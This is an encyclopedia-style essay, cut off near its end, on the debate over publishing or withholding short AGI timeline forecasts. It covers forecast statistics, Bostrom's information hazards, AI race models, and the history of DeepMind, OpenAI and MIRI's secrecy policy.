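# Secrecy and open discussion of short AI timelines

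## What an AI timeline is and what can be withheld about it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some forecasters expect AGI within a few years, and they disagree about whether to say so in public and how much of their reasoning to show. Publicizing these forecasts might bring AGI closer by attracting money or setting states against each other. But if forecasters keep them private, governments might be unprepared, and mistakes might go uncorrected because only a small group has seen the reasoning.

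According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's work. Definitions still differ. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at a forecasting group, sets a higher standard in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where AGI must at least match the best human at every cognitive task.

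The choice of milestone can move the predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, it was 2116. The review therefore distinguishes between the first existence of a capable system, its wide use, and its measurable effect on the economy or on security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Secrecy bears most on when a capable system first exists, because it would probably appear inside one company, whose staff would know before anyone else did.

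### Dates and distributions

A careful timeline is a probability distribution, with some chance for each year and some for "much later, or never". Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 spreads the chances like this (the numbers are invented):

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 9% | 64% |
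| 2031–2035 | 20% | 84% |
| after 2035, or never | 16% | 100% |

The modal year is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the year in which the forecaster's cumulative probability of AGI passes 50 percent, here 2029. The two differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. Although 2027 is the most likely year, this forecaster gives a 72 percent chance that it will end without AGI.

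Now suppose it does pass, and the forecaster has learned nothing else in the meantime. The remaining 72 points now make up the whole forecast, and half of them is 36. The old running total reaches 28 + 36 = 64 at the end of 2030, so the new median is the end of 2030. That is about a year and a half later than the old median, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

Journalists have confused modal years with medians when reporting on AI timelines. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which was their modal year, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time as 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's as 2031. By January 2026, these had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several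 newspapers compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians, which overstated the revision, and some implied that the group had originally been confident of 2027.

"Short timelines" now refers to forecasts that put substantial probability on AGI within a few years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT the phrase could mean advanced AI in 10 or 20 years. She also recalls that one author in 2016 wrote 8,500 words defending a chance of just over 10 percent by 2036. A person can have short timelines without an early median. Someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance in the next three years may spend nearly all their working time preparing for that case, because that is when the work would be urgent. Onlookers then easily conclude that the person expects AGI in three years, which is a much stronger claim.

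### What a forecaster can keep back

A person with a timeline has four separable things to publish or withhold:

1. The date, or better, the whole distribution.
2. The general reasons for it, such as trends in computing power, the record of past forecasts, or an argument from how people learn.
3. The particular technical route that the forecaster thinks will lead to AGI.
4. Internal evidence, such as unreleased results or a company's own measurements of how much of its research AI now does.

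Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start the company Safe Superintelligence, treated all four differently in one conversation. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever gave a date of 5 to 20 years. He also gave general reasons, saying he thinks that current methods will improve for a while and then run out, and that the speed and reliability of human learning prove something better is possible. When asked how a machine might learn that way, he said he had "a lot of opinions" but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". The only internal evidence he offered was that the company had made "quite good progress" over the past year. He did not explain whether he was protecting a trade secret or withholding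 something dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell which.

An argument for withholding one of the four does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a researcher might think AGI is near because techniques X and Y would work well together and nobody has yet combined them. Publishing that reason would invite readers to combine them, whereas publishing only "50 percent by 2029" would not. The researcher could also publish the full distribution and say that, for instance, 60 percent of the case for it rests on a technical idea that will stay private and 40 percent on public trends. Readers could not check the private part, but they would know how much of the case depended on it.

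The separation is incomplete, though. If the head of a well-funded laboratory moved their median from 2045 to 2029 overnight, competitors would guess that the laboratory had found something. Sutskever made a similar point that when one company gets there first and releases a product, others will not see how it works, but they will see "that something different is possible, and that is information". A forecast is weaker information than a working product, since anyone can announce a date. Internal evidence can also reveal technical information. Readers could learn which training method to try from a table showing that a new one worked, but a figure for the share of a company's code that AI writes would reveal very little about how to build the next model.

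It also matters who hears a timeline. Safety researchers use timelines to choose projects, and someone who expects AGI in three years has little reason to start a ten-year theory program. Rival developers have the most to gain from the technical route and the internal evidence, while investors can act on a date alone. Governments may respond by preparing for AGI or by trying to build it first. The public can press them to do either, if it believes the forecast. One reader who replied to Toner described a room of computational physicists laughing out loud at the suggestion that AI might soon do their jobs.

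A published essay reaches all five audiences at once. A private briefing can reach officials without reaching competitors, but the officials then have trouble finding anyone independent to check what they heard.

### How publicity might bring AGI closer

One way is by pointing researchers at a route to AGI. This is the narrowest of the mechanisms and the easiest to guard against, because it depends almost entirely on the third item in the list above. It also requires the route to be right. Most ideas about how to reach AGI have been wrong, so the expected harm from publishing any one of them is small unless publishing a correct one would do enormous harm, as those who worry about this believe it would.

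Optimistic forecasts can also attract capital and talent, which may speed up the development that the forecasters were trying to predict. Sarma and colleagues call the general effect reflexivity. Their example is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and Moore himself later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. A shared expectation about dates was enough to produce this effect, without any firm sharing a secret technique.

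The remaining mechanism is alarm among rival states. A warning about AGI usually has two parts: the technology will soon be very powerful, and building it in haste is dangerous for whoever builds it. The first part is easier to grasp. An official who understands only that part may decide that their country must build AGI before its adversaries do, and an adversary who sees the resulting program may decide the same.

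Investment and alarm can both contribute to a race, in which developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The term covers only part of the worry, because a mistaken date can attract investors as readily as a correct one.

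### What secrecy costs

Private reasoning goes unchecked, which should worry people in AGI forecasting, where even published work gets little scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues find that influential models typically come from a single team or individual, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them or check them for coding errors. They also cite an analysis of 95 past AI predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed. Someone who keeps a forecast's reasons private is relying on doing better than that record without outside help, and colleagues deciding whether to trust the forecast have to reconstruct the reasons themselves.

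Institutions cannot prepare for short AI timelines if they hear nothing about them. Toner's list of preparations includes safety research, an international consensus on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies so that adversaries cannot steal their most advanced systems. Advocates of early action thought such work could take years or decades. Officials' choices also depend on how much time they believe they have. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the lead time they assumed.

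Secrecy also produces claims that outsiders cannot test. The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is in productivity figures and code records that belong to the companies. Outsiders mostly have to rely on statements from researchers at those companies, who have reasons to emphasize how much AI contributes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium, so that someone could check the claims without making the data public. Outsiders also cannot score a private forecast afterwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues published theirs partly because concrete predictions, along with public disagreement from others, make it possible to see years later who was right.

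### The two positions

People who favor discretion point out that nobody can take back a published idea. They grant that one essay rarely changes the course of a technology, but they think the field is small enough for a good hint to matter. They also think forecasts attract investment faster than they encourage caution, because convincing an investor that AGI is near takes much less time than explaining why building it quickly is dangerous. They argue that the people who most need the forecast, chiefly safety researchers and a few officials, can hear it in private. If a public prediction fails, people may also ignore the forecaster's next warning, which might be correct.

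People who favor openness doubt that secrecy keeps much from the people it is aimed at. Rival developers employ capable researchers who can find the same routes, and many of those rivals are already moving as fast as they can. Foreign intelligence services can find out what a company is doing in other ways. Secrecy does keep information from legislators, independent scientists and voters, who might otherwise demand precautions. Kokotajlo makes the strongest form of this argument about building AGI itself. In *Training AGI in Secret*, an AI Futures Project post, he argues that secrecy would worsen both the risk of losing control of the system and the risk that a few people gain too much power through it. Someone who favors openness can still withhold technique X and technique Y, as long as others can examine the date, the general case for it and enough of the evidence.

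## 2010–2017: early AGI companies, information hazards and models of a race

People who want more discretion about AGI often begin their argument with the origins of the first AGI companies. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who has argued for years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, but who also helped some of the people who wanted to build it find money and allies.

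Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In those years Yudkowsky hosted the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. Legg also spoke at the conference, on how to measure intelligence, and his talk is listed on the *Singularity Summit* page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders and deeply influencing Thiel's early AI investments. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worried about AI, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent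 of DeepMind.

OpenAI came five years later, and fear played a more direct part in its founding. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, published blog posts about the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence. That May he emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had long warned about AI himself, gave a similar account in a 2023 interview. As Fortune (2023) reports it, he envisioned OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit to counterbalance Google, and he competed with Hassabis to recruit Sutskever, who was then at Google.

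In February 2023 Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Alton's *The end is nigh* repeats that phrase alongside the story of DeepMind's first funder.

The people who warned about AGI and the people who built it moved in the same small circle, and some of the builders give the warnings credit. It is much harder to say whether AGI research would have started later without the warnings, because nobody knows what Thiel, Hassabis, Altman and Musk would have done instead. Legg was already interested in AGI in 2001, when he proposed the term. Hassabis might or might not have found another investor within a year. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman recalls that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him. In such a marginal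 field, a single introduction could have mattered a great deal.

Even if the introduction mattered, it isn't clear that warnings about AI were responsible. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky at first wanted to accelerate the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, and came to fear AI later. Some of his early influence may have come from his enthusiasm, and keeping quiet about danger would not have prevented that influence.

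The stories also leave out people who read the warnings and decided not to work on AGI, because they founded no companies and drew no press coverage. Other readers went into safety research. If the warnings had never reached OpenAI's founders, people who cared less about safety might have filled the same gap a year or two later, which could have been worse. Altman's remark can't settle this, because he knows why he helped start OpenAI but not what would have happened if he hadn't. By 2023 Yudkowsky was also one of OpenAI's harshest critics, so the compliment was partly a jibe. The evidence for 2010 to 2015 is mostly testimony, whereas for later years there are also investment figures.

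These stories also differ from the dispute about timelines because the founders' decisions did not depend on when they expected AGI to arrive. They acted on the belief that AGI was possible and would be enormously powerful and, in OpenAI's case, that Google might end up controlling it. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have held all of those beliefs.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom, then at Oxford, supplied much of the vocabulary for this kind of problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of its types apply to AI timelines.

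A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The nearest equivalents in AI are source code and detailed training results. A timeline forecast rarely contains such details, unless the forecaster supports it with a company's internal evidence.

An idea hazard can arise without such details. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. A forecaster who correctly explains which combination of techniques will produce AGI creates an idea hazard.

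An attention hazard arises when someone points to ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the ones that work, so anyone who singles out a potent option shortens the search. A bare date such as "AGI by 2030" belongs in this category because it suggests to an investor or a defense ministry where to look, even though it contains no technique. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI also fits, since the idea of a machine with general intelligence was already decades old.

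The term "information hazard" covers only true information, so it doesn't fit forecasts well. A 30 percent chance of AGI by 2030 isn't simply correct or incorrect, as a genetic sequence is, and nobody can tell from one outcome whether it was a good estimate. But the evidence behind a forecast can be true, and forecasters who call a timeline hazardous usually mean the evidence.

Bostrom also describes a "signaling hazard" that discourages frank discussion. Some topics attract crackpots, and serious researchers avoid them for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. He says this unfairly damages the reputations of people who do work on such topics and leads the most capable researchers to neglect them. AGI was such a topic before 2015. A researcher at the time who privately expected AGI within 20 years had a reputational reason to stay quiet, apart from any concern that speaking would be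 dangerous, and colleagues could not easily tell which motive explained the silence.

Attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An organization that announces it has a dangerous reason for expecting AGI soon tells its rivals that there is something to find. MIRI faced this difficulty a few years later, when it stopped publishing most of its research. Hiding the reason's existence avoids the problem, but then outsiders cannot ask whether the secrecy is justified.

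The paper catalogues these harms, and Bostrom says he isn't trying to weigh them against the benefits of information. In his closing advice, he favors openness more than many people who use his term do. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, since society may invest too little in knowledge even after allowing for the harm. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to publish more. That seems to apply to officials who hear that AGI will be powerful but miss the warning that building it in haste is dangerous. Bostrom also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security.

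One of his examples does support private discussion. A study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Fed began to publish detailed transcripts of their meetings. Forecasters who argue about timelines in public may also become reluctant to say they were wrong, or to mention a hunch they can't yet defend. Debating in private and then publishing a conclusion would make it easier to share such hunches, but it would also hide how much the participants had disagreed.

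### Openness about science, capabilities and goals

OpenAI's launch in December 2015 made the question of openness practical, because the company had put "open" in its name. Musk's stated reason for openness was that the best protection against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible" to have it, so that no small group could hold the power alone. Safety researchers were divided. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands, and asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

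In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such AI to use it for the common good.

Openness about science and source code worries Bostrom most. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front at the end. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six more months to build after the AI is working. In a close race, a team that stops to build it loses the lead to someone less careful. The same happens to a team whose safety mechanism makes its AI run a hundred times slower. With many competitors near the front, at least one is likely to go ahead without safeguards.

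But he thinks the timing matters. If advanced AI is far off, anything researchers publish now would have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness has little downside. A developer could publish freely for years and then stop. But a developer that might stop later has not really promised to share the benefits, and sharing them was Musk's argument for openness.

Timelines fall under what Bostrom calls openness about capabilities and expectations, which covers what AI can currently do and when its developers expect further advances. He describes the effects of this openness as mixed. Better foresight helps society plan and helps direct money to safety research when it is most needed. A government that wants to take over the leading project could also use it to decide when and where to intervene, which could be good or bad depending on who would otherwise control the AI. In some models,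 this openness also makes the race worse. Bostrom notes that a developer might share such information only with audiences that seem likely to use it well, and he describes the disagreement about such selective sharing without taking a side. Technocrats fear a repeat of Europe's debate over genetically modified crops, in which public involvement arguably held up useful technology. Advocates of direct democracy reply that programmers, executives and officials should not decide something so important by themselves.

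Bostrom is much more favorable to openness about goals, plans and governance. If rivals expect to share in the benefits of someone else's success, they have less reason to cut corners to get there first. He also regards openness about safety techniques as entirely good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things.

Bostrom argues that society could plan better if it knew developers' capabilities and plans, and that it would not need their technical details or code. That supports publishing a predicted date for AGI and the general reasons for it, while withholding details of how to build it. It doesn't show that publishing the date is harmless, because his worry about racing also applies to openness about capabilities and expectations.

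His argument also exposes a common assumption on both sides, that bringing AGI closer is bad. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today and thinks advanced AI would probably extend their lives might accept considerable extra risk for an earlier arrival. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept much less. In either case, Bostrom expects somewhat more openness to change the speed of AI development only modestly, and he is more concerned about how close the race becomes.

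### How careful the leader can afford to be

Bostrom was also a co-author of the best-known model of such a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
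- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

*e* stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. μ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so a reckless team can overcome any gap in capability if μ is 0.5, but usually can't if μ is 10.

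Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. Call its safety level *s*. To win, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, and since a working AI of its own is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up is indifferent when the two are equal:

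*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), and therefore *s* = *D*/*e*.

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, while being less careful would mean the leader took extra risk without any benefit. So the leader chooses *D*/*e*, or total safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. When enmity *e* is 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In that case, the runner-up expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from conceding. To overtake, it would have to drop its safety level to just under 0.3, and would then expect slightly less than 0.3, so it concedes. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up would have expected 0.4 from conceding and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it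 would have overtaken. When *e* is 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely safe with the same lead.

### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case, in which capabilities are public, with two others. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

In the no-information case, all *n* teams are in the same position, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. It also accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). In the private-information case, a team's safety rises with its capability, because a strong team expects to win without taking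 risks and a weak one does not.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives an overall risk for each case. These are the results for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. People usually cite the paper for this result, which the paper calls a case of an information hazard. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, and safer when both skill and enmity matter less, as in the third row.

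This is because only weak teams are reckless when knowledge is private, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. With public knowledge, even two excellent teams will take risks if they are close in capability. A close race also becomes less likely as μ grows, but more slowly.

In the model, adding teams usually increases the risk. With μ = 2, maximum enmity and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent. This is relevant to OpenAI's founding, because the founders were adding a team to a race that they considered dangerous. They hoped for a winner that was more careful or shared the benefits, but the model doesn't include either possibility because its teams differ only in capability.

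### What a timeline would change

All three conditions concern who is ahead, and the model contains no dates. The teams choose their safety levels once, and then the race is over. If a trusted forecaster announced that AGI would arrive in 2030 instead of 2050, no team would learn anything about its lead, and *D* would not change. People who cite the paper as a reason to keep timelines secret therefore need an additional argument.

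A short timeline might draw in new teams, which would raise *n*, or convince governments that losing would be catastrophic, which would raise *e*. It might also lower μ, because skipping six months of testing gains a team almost nothing if AGI is 30 years away but could decide the winner if it is one year away. These effects are all plausible, but they are claims about how people react to forecasts, which the model takes as given.

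A better link is in one of the paper's footnotes. Armstrong and colleagues think that AI developers in 2013 were nearly ignorant of their own capability, though they admit that the idea of such a team sounds odd. Developers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which routes would lead there, so they couldn't tell how much those resources would help. A forecast date alone would not have told them, but the reasoning behind it might have. If a forecaster had written in 2013 that AGI would arrive by 2030 because progress depended mostly on computing power, a company with large data centers would have learned that it was strong, and a university department would have learned that it was weak. They would have moved from no information to private information, and possibly to public information, since outsiders can often estimate who owns the most computers. In the model, that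 move never reduces the risk and usually increases it.

The model therefore gives some support for publishing estimates of when AGI might arrive while withholding how to build it, but little support for withholding both.

The model also leaves out the main benefit that advocates of openness expect. It assumes that every team already knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and how much its precautions help, so it can't show the effect of a public warning. Real developers don't know this, and if they underestimate the danger, a warning could make them more careful out of self-interest, because a disaster is the worst outcome for them too. The model also doesn't let a longer notice period produce better safety techniques. The paper concedes in another footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which would make it harder for teams to agree to reduce enmity, one of the remedies it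 recommends.

### When luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, but in real research a weaker team can get lucky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model's structure but adds luck and replaces the several teams with two states. If one state has a net lead of *k* after both have chosen their precautions, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a net lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 86 percent when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results converge on those of *Racing to the Precipice*, including the leader's safety level of *D*/*e*.

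More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is tempting only if it's likely to change who wins. With decisiveness in the model, having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, but public information is now safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, private information becomes safer than public information above *m* = 6.

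Public knowledge of capabilities can either reduce or increase risk-taking. If two states discover that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to take risks. If they discover that they are close, they may start cutting corners, but this effect shrinks quickly as *m* falls, because even close rivals gain little from cutting corners when luck plays a large part. When capabilities are private, weak states keep taking risks because they fear that they are behind, and that fear fades more slowly as *m* falls.

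Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would think it was hopelessly behind and give up. But he offered no proof, and the US Air Force, which had privately reached its own alarming estimates, pressed for more missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the error, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four years later the United States had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure of the real numbers might have prevented the buildup. They use Sputnik as an example of the opposite danger. Its launch in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet program was slightly ahead, and the United States, which had not been in a hurry, put its first satellite into orbit four months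 later.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. They were picked to give one example of each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, with no measure of how much safety anyone gave up. Building 1,000 missiles also differs from launching an untested technology too early. Still, the missile case offers AI the plausible lesson that a boast without evidence can speed up a rival more than the truth would have.

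Unlike the earlier paper, this one ties its results to timelines. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states expecting rapid progress will probably also believe the race is decisive. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were sure enough to forecast how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose to 0.4 percent of US economic output by 1944, and the scientists went ahead with the first test although some still worried it might ignite the atmosphere. The United States had also entered the war by then and feared a German bomb, so confidence about the date is not the only explanation. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for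 the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

The paper therefore warns that hype can raise the risk unnecessarily if it leads people to believe wrongly that progress is rapid and certain. Its example was the excitement over large language models, because experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. That view was common at the time, but expert forecasts have since moved much closer. The warning also leaves out the danger from correct forecasts. In the paper's model, a race that really is decisive is more dangerous than one that isn't, so a correct forecast that persuades two states their race is decisive could also lead them to cut corners.

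However, a race that is expected to end soon is not necessarily a decisive one. A forecaster might expect AGI within three years because a dozen different approaches look promising, in which case any of several developers could get there first and a small lead would be worth little. Another might expect AGI in 20 years but be certain that whoever has the most computing power will win, which describes a more decisive race despite the longer timeline. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with a clear path from effort to success, as when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and a date alone gives little idea of how clear the path is. If a forecaster predicts AGI by 2030, a rival state has less reason to abandon its precautions if the forecaster adds that nobody knows which approach will work than if they add that the largest computer will get there first.

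## 2017–2021: MIRI's undisclosed reasons for expecting AGI soon

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In her October 2021 essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled that an attendee at an AI conference in Asilomar, California, in early 2017 had remarked on a "short timelines bug" going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away, and Taylor counted MIRI's leaders among those who changed their minds.

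MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed supporters to a strategy update that discussed "changes to our AI forecasts". In that update, *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff concluded that shorter timelines were more likely than they had thought, and they listed some of the evidence. AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, which would draw in talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab had made AGI their stated goal, and other researchers were more willing to think about it. Groups associated with AGI showed clearer signs of profitability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had gone from losing to weak professionals to dominating the best ones within months, without a new conceptual breakthrough.

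A footnote describes this list as "far from exhaustive". It doesn't say whether the missing reasons were secret or merely too minor to include.

The forecast was mild by later standards. On average, MIRI's researchers gave moderately higher odds to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They had reached no consensus, and their combined estimate still put "medium-to-high probability" on nobody having developed AGI by 2035. Three of the four published reasons concern money and attention, so anyone who accepted them had some cause to worry about publicity.

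MIRI also said it would keep some exploratory safety research private at least through late 2017. It wanted to reduce the risk of slightly shortening AGI timelines and to spare researchers from weighing the safety of each new result. It favored a norm under which all research groups, when unsure, would lean toward withholding results that might hasten AGI.

### Nondisclosed by default

In November 2018 MIRI extended this practice to most of its research. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

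MIRI's work at the time aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means getting clear enough about a concept such as "optimization" to discuss it without talking nonsense. He gave five reasons for keeping that work private:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes.
- Half-finished ideas would not help outsiders much. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.
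- Researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to write up their intuitions or defend them to a wide audience.
- Insights about alignment, meaning how to make an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, might also help people build more capable AI. Researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, the policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety later, before wider release.

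Only the fourth and fifth reasons involve an information hazard, and even those are partly about researchers' state of mind. Soares reported that staff had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. Their brainstorming went further in closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private.

Soares used two comparisons to explain why the hazard of publishing was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and if alignment research resembled it, MIRI should publish as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, so publishing alignment research that resembled it might speed up AGI. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in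 advance which of the two alignment research would resemble.

Soares reasoned that this hazard matters less if current methods are already close to AGI, because a new theory of optimization would then have no time to influence how developers build it. He thought short timelines were at least plausible, but MIRI's staff disagreed about them, and he didn't want a publication policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. So the capability argument for secrecy depended mostly on the possibility that AGI was still far away. The policy covered research results, and Soares didn't present it as a rule against discussing dates.

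Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and get outside criticism. He thought it would also make fundraising harder, because donors would see less of MIRI's work, and that MIRI would lose some of the benefit of helping researchers elsewhere. He said he was describing what he believed, not giving an argument that should convince any rational person.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* describes MIRI as the first organization to stop openly publishing all its findings, in a field where researchers routinely posted papers online before peer review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful whether or not it was a good idea, and told Axios it would generate "data for the community" about what happens when a research group does this.

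### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019, two years after leaving MIRI, Taylor published a blog post called *The AI Timelines Scam*. It opens with an AI organization that she doesn't name, and which makes three claims:

1. AGI will probably arrive in the next 20 years.
2. Many of the organization's reasons for believing this are secret.
3. They are secret because they would help people build AGI even sooner.

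A colleague who heard this called it a very good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he had immediately given the most likely explanation.

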